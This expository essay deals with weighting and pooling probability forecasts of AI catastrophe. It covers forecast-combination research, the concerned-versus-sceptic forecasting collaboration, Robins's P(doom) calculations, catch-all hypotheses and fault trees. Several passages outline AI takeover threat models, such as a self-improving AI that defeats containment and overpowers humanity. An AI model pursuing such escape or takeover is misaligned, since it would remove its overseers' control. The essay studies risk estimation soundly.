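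An analyst could therefore defend very different weights, depending on which questions seem most like the question of catastrophe. Applied to the tournament's median probabilities that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, they give these results:

| Questions used for scoring | Weights | Pooled risk |
|---|---|---|
| Four AI benchmark results | All on experts | 12% |
| All 38 questions | About half each | 7.1% |
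| Two climate questions | Mostly or entirely on superforecasters | As low as 2.1% |

The equal weights in the middle row follow from equal accuracy. With the Brier score,

score of the mixture = w₁ × score 1 + w₂ × score 2 − w₁w₂ × (average squared gap between the two forecasts)

If the two scores are equal, the first two terms add up to the same number whatever the weights are, and the last term lowers the score most when each weight is one half. For example, the 20% and 60% models each score 0.28 alone, and their equally weighted average scores 0.24. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves a more general version of this result and suggests that equal accuracy is a reasonable default assumption when nobody knows which forecaster is better.

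Before these results, some people gave superforecasters more weight. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which discusses biological catastrophes, preferred their estimates for three reasons. One was their track record, but the paper called the evidence for this scant, and the tournament weakens it further.

### Whether accuracy carries over to catastrophe

The benchmark questions look the most relevant, and other evidence is consistent with the results on them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking accuracy on such intermediate questions. It describes a forecasting experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress by the widest margins. Machine learning researchers improved by the second year, but superforecasters kept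 underestimating progress.

Weights based on those results would already be out of date. In a survey from April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. Giving superforecasters little weight because they used to expect slow progress would correct for an error they no longer seem to make. Unlike a fixed statistical model, people can learn between the scoring and the forecast.

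The larger difficulty is that accuracy in the tournament was almost unrelated to views on existential risk. People who disagree about catastrophe often agree about the near future. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. If two groups give identical short-range forecasts, every mixture of them gets the same score, so stacking can't determine their weights. If the concerned and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration had made the same near-term forecasts, any pooled estimate between their estimates of 20% and 0.12% would have fitted the outcomes equally well.

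A survey of 421 people who forecast AI progress in 2025 also found no clear difference in accuracy between the camps. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares those who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. On five benchmarks, the first group's average score was −0.014 and the second's was 0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

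In the same survey, accuracy on one question did not always carry over to others about the same year. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. But the median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. OpenAI also raised its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological and similar weapons. The forecasters had given that change, from medium to high, only a 30% chance. Any forecast of catastrophe depends on AI's effects on the world, which these last two questions were about, so a good record on benchmarks seems a poor reason to trust someone's estimate of the risk.

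### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Even when the scored questions are the right ones, there may be too few of them. With ten questions, the 20% and 60% models may get very uneven weights by chance. If each question has a 40% chance of resolving yes, the best weights are equal. But about 17% of the time, two or fewer questions resolve yes and stacking puts all the weight on the 20% model. Another 17% or so of the time, six or more resolve yes and it puts all the weight on the 60% model. So stacking discards one of two equally useful models in about a third of cases.

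Fitted weights can score worse than equal weights even when the best weights are unequal. If half of all questions resolve yes, the best weighting gives the 60% model three times the weight of the 20% model. The table shows the expected Brier score on new questions in both situations.

| Weights | 40% resolve yes | 50% resolve yes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.240 | 0.260 |
| Fitted to 10 questions | 0.257 | 0.265 |
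| Fitted to 20 questions | 0.251 | 0.259 |

With ten questions, equal weights do better than fitted weights in both columns. With 20, fitted weights do barely better when the best weights are three to one, and still do worse when the best weights are equal.

Economists call this pattern, in which simple averages often beat weights designed to be optimal, the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis with the explanation that the error in estimating the weights is larger than the gain from using them. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that sudden changes in the world can also make fitted weights less accurate. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) partly disagrees, arguing that the usual tests often can't detect a real advantage for fitted weights and that better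 ways of estimating the weights can avoid the problem. Better estimation may help people who forecast daily financial returns, the paper's example, but 38 questions would still be very few for fitting weights. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in two experts' calibration takes 1,546 judgments.

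Influenza forecasters can test such weights on far more data than AI risk will have for years. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combines weekly forecasts of hospital admissions from about 30 teams by taking their unweighted median. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared this with six alternatives that gave more weight to teams with better recent scores. The table shows each alternative's error on national forecasts divided by the unweighted median's error, so a figure below one is an improvement.

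| Weighted average and scoring period | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, last 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Median, last 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Median, last 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Mean, last 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mean, last 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Mean, last 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

At least one alternative beat the unweighted median in each of the three seasons, but no single alternative beat it in all three. The method that was most accurate in 2024–25 had more than twice the unweighted median's error two years earlier. Fitted weights did better on forecasts for individual states and territories, where both two-week versions beat the unweighted median every season, by between 2% and 13%. Frutos and colleagues nevertheless think the unweighted median may be preferable until another method beats it more consistently.

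Fitted weights seem to help most when the same forecasters stay accurate over time. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) recommends the unweighted median when teams' relative accuracy is unstable. Some teams forecasting Covid-19 cases fell from among the best to among the worst within weeks. Teams' relative accuracy was steadier for deaths, and the forecasting project switched to fitted weights for those forecasts in November 2021.

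A compromise is to let track records shift the weights only moderately. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated eight experts who answered 20 calibration questions. Tuning the weights for the best score on those questions gave almost all the weight to one or two experts, and did little or no better than equal weights on new questions. Untuned weights, which still favoured accurate experts, reduced the error by 13% to 19%. However, the new questions came from the same simulated process as the old ones, and the equivalent assumption is the most doubtful one for AI catastrophe.

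Equal weights have done well against weights fitted to limited data, but usually when the forecasters had roughly similar skill. That record isn't evidence that each of the three fictional models should get a weight of one third. Equal weighting also gives each near-duplicate model a full share, and stacking can't correct for that without outcomes to fit.

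## Weighting whole worldviews by judgment

Past outcomes provide too little evidence about which model of AI catastrophe to trust, so people usually choose the weights by judgment and often assign them to whole worldviews. A worldview here is a set of answers to connected questions, such as how soon AI will surpass people, how hard it is to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend (the alignment problem), and how well governments and companies respond to warnings.

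### Why the weights go on bundles

The answers tend to be correlated because they depend on one another. Someone who expects AI to become far more capable within months will also expect developers to have little time to fix faulty systems and governments little time to react. Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023), in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, trace Soares's disjunctive model to such linked beliefs, namely that alignment is extremely hard, that AI takes off fast, and that countermeasures are unlikely to work. Their work grew out of the *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), an attempt to map the main hypotheses about AI risk and how they relate.

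Weighting each answer separately produces combinations of views that nobody holds, as the random draws in Bates's survey did. Some evidence suggests that keeping answers consistent also improves forecasts. In *Does each forecaster hold one world model?*, FutureSearch grouped related questions into themes, compared each AI agent's forecasts with a single view of the world for each theme, and revised the ones that didn't fit. The revisions improved every agent's accuracy. This supports keeping each worldview intact, but it doesn't help an analyst choose between them.

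### Two worldviews that barely moved

The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration shows what such bundles look like in practice. In spring 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

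| Median answer | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI beats human cognition in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

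The groups agree that very capable AI is likely this century but disagree about what happens afterwards, and how fast. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started by observing that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents.

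Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group put more weight on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future. Readers of the study questioned whether this is a general difference in outlook. One suggested that anyone predicting a break with precedent has to give a longer argument than someone who can point to the lack of precedent. Another noticed that the concerned group's summary of its own case began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, and that the sceptics' summary of that case left this out. If that claim is the main point of disagreement, both groups may distrust long chains of conditions but disagree about whether catastrophe or survival requires one. The dispute would then be about the form of the model, so better estimates of the individual steps wouldn't settle it.

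The discussion changed the pooled estimate only modestly. With equal weights, a linear pool of the two medians fell from 12.6% to 10.1%, and a logarithmic pool from 1.8% to 1.7%. Many participants didn't attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding isn't a good explanation for why the disagreement persisted. Discussion also changed few minds in the institute's 2022 tournament, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, so more of it seems unlikely to produce weights that everyone accepts.

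One reader went further and argued that a complicated argument that doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough. This is less convincing because the organisers picked superforecasters who were already sceptical instead of picking them at random.

### The Analytica model

Martin and colleagues built software that lets a user combine worldviews like these. It runs in Analytica, a program that represents a calculation as a diagram of linked variables. The software has weights at three levels.

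For the inside view, the user enters a credence for each of Carlsmith's six premises, and the software multiplies them. The user can also give weight to other people's answers. Open Philanthropy asked several AI safety researchers to review Carlsmith's report and supply their own credences. Their credences gave a median risk of 9.15%. A few reviewers have no total because they were reluctant to accept the six-premise breakdown.

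For the outside view, the user enters two credences, each from 0 (these general considerations imply no risk) to 1 (they imply certain catastrophe), and sets a weight for each. The last weight is for the inside view as a whole. The software fixes the outside view's weight at 1, so a setting of 3 makes the inside view count three times as much. It reports the inside-view risk, the outside-view risk and the combined risk.

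The article describes these as relative weights but doesn't print the combining formula. If the software takes an ordinary weighted average, then with an inside-view weight of r,

combined risk = (r × inside-view risk + outside-view risk) / (r + 1)

In the three-model example, the step-by-step model (5%) and the many-safeguards model (40%) are both based on causal reasoning, so the analyst could give them equal weight within the inside view and use the track-record model (0.5%) as the outside view. Linear pooling then gives an inside-view estimate of 22.5%. The table also shows the result of averaging log odds at both levels.

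| Inside view to outside view | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 17.0% | 7.0% |
| 1 to 1 | 11.5% | 3.0% |

The software favoured the inside view by default, though the article doesn't state by how much. One of the authors later discussed the model with fellows of PIBBSS, a research programme, and reported that the fellows wanted equal weights. They argued that financial markets hadn't reacted as though transformative AI were near, that interest rates also suggested a lower risk, and that few outsiders had seriously examined the arguments, especially those about alignment. They also mentioned that we see no sign of alien civilisations. A tendency for civilisations to destroy themselves could explain this, but an AI that took over from its makers might still be visible.

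These reasons date from 2023. The point about scrutiny has weakened since July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling on the US government to help pace AI development because of the risk of losing control. The point about markets needs checking against current prices. The fellows also thought that Carlsmith's chain was biased towards optimism. Giving the outside view more weight would not correct that bias, and would usually lower the estimate further.

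An outside view can also produce a high estimate of risk, depending on the reference class. Martin and colleagues discuss five. Past predictions of extinction, visions of the future and forecasts of transformative technology have often been wrong, partly because people underestimate how strongly others will respond to a warning. But if AI belongs with newly arrived intelligent species, the record is alarming. The fifth class, claims that this century is the most important in history, can support either side. Such a claim looks improbable for a century picked at random, but Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argues that economic growth is already too fast to last more than a few thousand years, which makes a dramatic change soon more plausible. Choosing a reference class therefore takes as much judgment as choosing a credence in Carlsmith's chain.

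The software can also replace each credence with a spread of possible values. At the widest spread the article plots, the median risk from Carlsmith's numbers falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes. The weighted average should use the mean, for the same reason as with Bates's survey. With equal weights and an outside view of 0.5%, the average is 2.75% using the mean and 0.6% using the median.

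Spreads based on the reviewers' disagreements bring back the problem that bundling is supposed to solve, because Martin and colleagues treat the six answers as independent while acknowledging that they probably aren't. Half of the figures in the resulting distribution are below 1%, even though the reviewers' median was 9.15%.

### From 3.38% to 17.42%

Robins (2026) did a similar calculation by hand in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ruins humanity's future. Robins based the inside view on a list of claims compiled by the podcaster Liron Shapira, each of which would be a reason to reject the case for doom.

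| Claim | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| AGI isn't coming soon | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 15% |
| People can solve alignment for superintelligent AI | 20% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 25% |
| People would spot a misaligned AGI and stop it | 30% |
| Unaligned superintelligence would spare us | 1% |
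| Once alignment is solved, we'll enjoy peace | 80% |

These figures reproduce the published total of 42.22% if doom can happen in two ways. Superhuman AI arrives in 94% of futures (0.95 × 0.99). In about half of those, or 47.5% of all futures, it is dangerous, amoral and unaligned, and tries to take over. Robins gives people a 30% chance of stopping it and a 1% chance of being spared if they don't, so 69.3% of attempts end in doom, which contributes 32.9 percentage points. In the remaining 46.6% of futures, superhuman AI is harmless or well behaved, but there is still a 20% chance that people don't get to live in peace, which adds 9.3 points.

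Robins then gave 60% of the weight to superforecasters, whose median estimate was 0.88% in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey:

0.60 × 0.88% + 0.40 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Averaging log odds with the same weights gives 4.9%. Robins noted that a logarithmic adjustment was an equally available choice, and called the 60% largely arbitrary.

| Weight on superforecasters | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log odds |
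|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25.7% | 11.1% |
| 60% | 17.4% | 4.9% |
| 80% | 9.1% | 2.1% |

The two inputs refer to different events. The superforecasters' 0.88% is the probability that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Robins treated this as a weaker condition than extinction, and if doom means extinction, the superforecasters' probability of doom would have to be 0.88% or less. But more than a fifth of Robins's inside view comes from futures in which no AI takes over, and some bad outcomes in those futures, such as a permanent dictatorship, might leave almost everyone alive. A superforecaster could consistently give this broader kind of doom a probability above 0.88%.

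This mismatch barely affects the linear result, because the inside view accounts for 16.9 of the 17.4 points. If the superforecasters' figure for the right event were 5%, the linear pool would rise to 19.9%. The logarithmic pool would rise from 4.9% to 13.1%, so matching the events carefully matters much more under that rule.

A year earlier, Robins had used the same list of claims and reached a far lower figure. In the first version of that post, *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025), Robins multiplied the inside view by three "Bayes factors": 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters expected humanity to be fine, and 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed unworried. Together they cut any inside-view estimate by 91%, so 30.6% became 2.76%. An updated version raised the inside view to 37.5% and the result to 3.38%.

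Robins mistakenly multiplied probabilities by Bayes factors, which should multiply odds. Applying the same factors to the odds would have turned 37.5% into 5.1%. The error is larger for higher starting probabilities. As a commenter pointed out, the method could never give an answer above 9%, so even someone with an inside view of 99% would have ended up at 8.9%, rather than the 90% that multiplying the odds would have given.

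Robins dropped two of the three factors in 2026 for other reasons. The failed-predictions factor had grouped AI researchers with religious prophets and cranks. Robins thought a better group would be leading experts who warn that their own field could cause extinction, and could think of only one other such field, nuclear weapons. Robins also argued that the absence of past extinctions proves nothing, because nobody would be here to notice one. This is only partly convincing, because the original list of failed predictions included mass famine and global totalitarianism, which people would have survived to notice.

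Robins concluded that developers may keep building AI despite believing it is dangerous, because they want its benefits or fear that rivals will build it anyway. Officials may have missed the risk or been afraid to mention it. A commenter who identified as a government official had advised ignoring officials' views. By 2026, leading developers were also warning about the risk openly.

Robins's estimate of the probability of doom rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in a year, and nearly all of the increase came from changing the method. The old factors would have given 3.8% with the new inside view, while the new weights would have given 15.5% with the old inside view. Most of the increase therefore reflected a new opinion about whom to trust rather than the year's AI news.

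### Three meanings of a weight

A weight of 60% can mean a 60% credence that a worldview is true. If exactly one of the worldviews is true, the weighted average of their risk estimates gives the overall risk, by the law of total probability. This is the only one of the three meanings that justifies the average.

A worldview's weight can also express trust in the people who hold it, which is how Robins explained the 60%. That trust can differ from credence in the worldview itself. Someone might consider superforecasters the best forecasters but think their picture of AI is only 30% likely to be right, because superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions.

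One way to turn trust into a probability is to treat the superforecasters' answer as evidence. Going from 42.22% to 17.42% cuts the odds of doom by a factor of about 3.5. That cut is justified if superforecasters are 3.5 times as likely to give such a low figure when doom isn't coming as when it is. If they would dismiss the risk either way, as someone who suspects them of neglecting AI might think, their answer is almost no evidence and the estimate should stay near 42%. If they reliably notice real dangers, the estimate should fall far below 17.42%. The 4.9% from averaging log odds corresponds to a ratio of about 14. Robins considered using a Bayes factor and decided, correctly, that Bayes' theorem alone doesn't determine one. But it's easier to argue about how superforecasters would behave in each case than about a bare 60%.

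Finally, a weight can be a share of resources. Open Philanthropy popularised the term "worldview diversification" for dividing a budget among worldviews instead of spending it all according to the most plausible one. A funder may have good reasons to give a worldview a larger share than the funder's credence in it, for example because the first grants in a neglected field may do the most good, or because building expertise early keeps options open.

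Suppose a funder has a 10% credence in the concerned group's worldview and a 90% credence in the sceptics', but gives 30% of its budget to work that matters most under the concerned group's worldview. The groups' final estimates were 20% and 0.12%, so the funder's credences imply a risk of 2.1%. An outsider who mistook the budget shares for credences would calculate 6.1%. The budget might be sensible, but an outsider can't infer from it how likely the funder thinks catastrophe is.

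### Arbitrary weights and overlapping views

People can pick weights that give the answer they wanted. Robins believed the risk was between 1% and 5% before writing the 2025 post, and acknowledged that getting an estimate in the middle of that range was a warning sign of confirmation bias. A commenter suspected that Robins would have chosen different factors if the inside view had come out differently. In a later debate with Shapira, Robins revised the factors and the estimate rose to 8%. Choosing the weights before calculating the inside view would make it harder to steer the result, but the weights would be just as subjective.

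An analyst can also report the weight at which a decision changes, which avoids having to defend a single weight. If a regulator would act on a risk above 10%, then with Robins's two inputs, linear pooling justifies action when the inside view gets more than 22% of the weight, while logarithmic pooling requires more than 57%. Two officials who would give the inside view 30% and 50% would both act under linear pooling, and neither would act under logarithmic pooling, so they have to agree on the pooling rule but not on the weight.

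Overlap between worldviews is a harder problem. Martin and colleagues mention that, by some counts, AI safety researchers hold as many as five partly overlapping worldviews. They warn against simply counting the arguments on each side, because many rest on the same assumptions. Here too, equal weighting counts near-duplicates in full, so adding two more track-record models at 0.5% to the three-model example lowers the linear pool from 15.2% to 9.3%.

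Setting weights at several levels, as in the Analytica model, reduces this problem. If the outside view gets half the weight however many models it contains, the result stays at 11.5%. The analyst still has to decide which models to group together. The comparison with newly arrived species is an outside view in form, but it is also the concerned group's starting point, so placing it in the outside view would let that group's worldview influence both sides.

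Two worldviews can also both be partly right. For example, AI might take off as fast as the concerned group expects, and institutions might still respond as well as the sceptics hope. Credences in the two worldviews then don't have to sum to one, and neither worldview's estimate is the risk in the mixed case. The analyst could add the mixture as a third worldview with its own estimate, but with several disputed questions the number of possible mixtures soon becomes unmanageable.

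An outside view may already include the inside view. Superforecasters who have studied the arguments for AI risk presumably give them some credence. Their 0.88% is what someone would get by giving Robins's inside view a weight of 2.1% and assuming no risk otherwise. Robins's linear pool puts 60% of the weight on the superforecasters' estimate and 40% on the inside view, so the inside view's total weight is 41% (60% of 2.1%, plus 40%). On this reading, the superforecasters are giving a different answer to the question Robins was trying to settle, which is how much to believe the inside view, rather than offering a rival model of the world.

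That makes it hard to justify either rule here. Averaging probabilities suits rival models, one of which is right, but a forecast that already takes both models into account isn't a rival model. Averaging log odds suits judges who have each considered everything, but Robins's 42.22% deliberately leaves out other people's opinions. It would be more consistent for Robins to treat the superforecasters' low credence as one of several reasons for choosing a particular weight for the inside view, and then average that view with an outside view based only on past cases.

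Using credences as weights also assumes that the list of worldviews is complete. Robins's 60% and 40% leave nothing for a third view. Martin and colleagues suggest that outside views can partly compensate for the unknown problems in a detailed model. An outside view can correct for general overconfidence, since a record of failed predictions is a reason to trust any new prediction less. But such a record contains no information about a particular danger nobody has thought of, and giving the outside view more weight lowers the estimate even if the missing danger would have raised it.

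## When the right model is missing from the list

To allow for the possibility that every listed model is wrong, an analyst also needs to estimate the chance that they are all wrong and the risk of catastrophe if they are.

### The chance that an argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the calculation for a single argument. If a safety report puts a disaster at one in a billion, that is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. The total risk is

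risk = (risk if sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance it is flawed)

Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of disaster if it is. The second term is then one in a million, which is 1,000 times the report's own figure of one in a billion. Even if a more refined calculation cut the report's figure to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

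The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine a physics paper that put the risk of a particle collider turning the Earth into "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far more than the risk it was estimating. The collider had been running for five years when other researchers noticed a gap in the argument. It relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that hadn't. Their corrected estimate was still tiny, at less than one in a trillion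 per year.

Some estimates are so low that the second term is practically all that matters, because nobody can be equally sure of having made no mistake. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of a later collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

The same formula lowers very high estimates. If an argument puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 99% but has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 20% if the argument is flawed, the combined estimate is 89.1% + 2%, or 91.1%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 1% to 8.9%.

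Ord and colleagues think the correction matters little for moderate estimates, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. That is true when flaws are rare, as they may be in physics, but models of AI catastrophe rest on much weaker foundations. If an argument for a 10% risk has a 30% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 30% if it is flawed, the overall risk is 16%.

If two independent arguments for the same conclusion each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 in 10,000. Models of AI risk share too many assumptions to be independent in this way, so agreement among them is less reassuring.

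### A catch-all in the three-model example

A catch-all entry applies the same formula to a whole list. As before, giving it 20% of the weight leaves the three fictional models contributing 12.1 percentage points, so the linear pool is

12.1% + 0.2 × (risk if all three are wrong)

The total therefore lies between 12.1% and 32.1%.

| Assumption about the catch-all | Its risk | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|
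| Catastrophe is impossible | 0% | 12.1% |
| It matches the base rate from past cases | 0.5% | 12.2% |
| It matches the average of the listed models | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Catastrophe is as likely as not | 50% | 22.1% |
| Catastrophe is certain | 100% | 32.1% |

Using the base rate as the catch-all's estimate counts the track-record model twice, raising its effective weight from 27% to 47%. Using the average of the listed models gives the same result as having no catch-all. That would be reasonable if the list were a fair sample of all possible models, but people list the models that come to mind most easily.

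The 50% figure depends on how the analyst divides the outcomes, so it isn't neutral. If loss of control, misuse and no catastrophe are equally likely, the catch-all's risk becomes 67% and the total becomes 25.5%.

It is more honest to report a range. An analyst who thinks the unknown models would put the risk somewhere between 1% and 40% can report a total of 12.3% to 20.1%. A catch-all makes a larger relative difference when the listed models give a low estimate. With the weights that favour the track-record model (20%, 10% and 70%), the pooled estimate was 5.4% without a catch-all, but could be anywhere from 4.3% to 24.3% with one.

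These limits hold only for linear pooling. Under logarithmic pooling, even a catch-all with a small weight can pull the total arbitrarily close to 0% or 100% if its own risk is close enough to that extreme.

### Whether evidence can change its weight

The usual objection to a catch-all is that it makes no predictions, so nobody can tell whether new evidence supports it. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate the problem with a food inspector who tests five dishes at a restaurant for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen follows the hygiene rules and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive, which has a probability of one in 10 billion if the kitchen follows the rules and about one in 3,000 if it doesn't. If those are the only two possibilities and they start out equally likely, the inspector should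 be more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen isn't following the rules.

The inspector then realises that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every result positive. If all three explanations had started with equal weight, the probability that dirty kitchen practices explain the results would fall to 0.03%. The evidence has not changed, but the original list left out the best explanation.

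Wenmackers and Romeijn conclude that a catch-all should have no definite weight and no definite probability for the evidence. The inspector can then calculate that a dirty kitchen is about three million times as probable as a clean one, but not how probable a dirty kitchen is. When the inspector names the new explanation, he or she gives it some of the catch-all's weight and keeps the ratio between the old explanations the same.

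In the earlier example of Bayesian model averaging, the three fictional models put the probability of the accident at 30%, 60% and 10%, so their weights relative to one another are still 30 to 60 to 10. But if a catch-all started with 20%, its new weight depends on how likely the accident was under models nobody has written down.

| Probability of the accident under the catch-all | Catch-all's new weight | Combined risk |
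|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 23.8% to 30.7% |
| 90% | 40% | 15.3% to 55.6% |

A regulator who needs a probability can't do much with ratios alone. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, De Canson (2024) argues that we can judge how likely a catch-all is without knowing what it contains. Someone given a wrapped book by a friend who loves experimental literature can reasonably think it is probably neither a novel nor a poetry collection, even if they can't say what else it might be. Similarly, physicists who know how many past theories failed have reason to expect their current ones to fail too. De Canson adds that many listed hypotheses are just as hard to assess as a catch-all.

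The record of failed forecasts about technology is a good guide to the catch-all's weight, and could support 20% or considerably more. It is less help in choosing the catch-all's risk estimate, because it doesn't show whether the true risk is higher or lower than the listed models' estimates.

New models also create a problem, because after an accident anyone can write one that would have predicted it perfectly. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method can therefore lose the standard guarantee that enough evidence will shift the weight to the true hypothesis once it is on the list. The paper restores a version of the guarantee by giving new hypotheses no credit for old evidence. Under that rule, the inspector couldn't blame the test strips based on the first five dishes and would have to run more tests. That seems too strict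 for a kitchen, but it is a sensible precaution against models of AI risk that people build around the latest incident.

### Missing rivals and missing pathways

A catch-all stands for missing rivals, which are unlisted accounts of the same danger that would replace the listed models if they were right. A missing rival can raise or lower the estimate. A missing pathway is another way for the catastrophe to happen, so it adds to the risk even if a listed model is exactly right about its own pathway.

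In the earlier example, misuse at 10% and power-seeking AI at 5% gave a total risk of 14.5% because the two were independent. Averaging them would give 7.5%, which is lower than the risk from misuse alone. The total would be 10% if power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe only when misuse did too, and 15% if the two could never happen together. Overlap matters more when the risks are larger. Two risks of 40% each give a total of 64% if they are independent, but the total could be anywhere from 40% to 80% depending on how much they overlap.

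Engineers represent such combinations in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to its causes. An AND gate means that every cause below it is necessary, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a tree in which an AI improves itself until it can overpower humanity. Near the top, an AND gate joins six conditions:

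- Such self-improvement is possible.
- Someone builds an AI capable of it.
- Attempts to contain the AI fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from causing harm.

Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on their tree because many of the quantities were too uncertain. They also note that AI could cause great harm in other ways. A tree for all AI catastrophes would therefore need an OR gate above theirs, joining it to misuse and other routes.

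The routes are unlikely to be independent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that competition between developers can weaken safeguards, and that careless organisations can give AI systems too much access. Either could make several routes more likely at once. They also include a route that is easy to leave out, in which people gradually and permanently lose their influence over the future without any sudden disaster. Suppose a civilisation-scale disaster has a 10% chance of happening and a 30% chance of doing permanent damage if it does, while gradual loss of influence adds another 2%. The total risk of a permanent catastrophe is 5%, but an analyst who considered only sudden disasters would report 3%.

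When a pathway is missing, the analyst has to work out which models omit it. Suppose misuse has an independent 10% chance of causing the catastrophe in the three-model example. The table adds misuse to each model that omits it, then pools the three models with equal weights.

| Models that omit misuse | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 5.3% |
| Step-by-step and many-safeguards | 20.3% | 8.2% |
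| All three | 23.7% | 20.4% |

The middle row is probably the right one, because a record of failed predictions of disaster would normally cover disasters from any cause. A mistake about this would have a large effect under logarithmic pooling. Adding misuse to the track-record model raises its estimate from 0.5% to 10.5%, which multiplies its odds by about 23 and raises the pooled estimate from 8.2% to 20.4%.

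### Finding the scenarios nobody has listed

Risk models that work through specific scenarios can cover only a few of them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., September 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, who warned that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the total risk. For example, if ten independent routes to catastrophe each have a 2% chance, the total risk is 18.3%, but a model that covers only three of them gives 5.9%.

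Jackson and colleagues consider such models useful for finding the most important routes and comparing safety measures, but less suitable for setting risk thresholds or showing that a system is safe. If a model hasn't overestimated the scenarios it covers, its total is a lower bound on the risk, because adding the missing scenarios can't reduce it. A regulator can still conclude that the risk is unacceptable when the total exceeds the limit, but a total below the limit doesn't show that the system is safe.

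Nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough. According to Jackson and colleagues, coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, where analysts have detailed catalogues of how attacks unfold. Loss of control is harder to cover because there are no past cases to start from.

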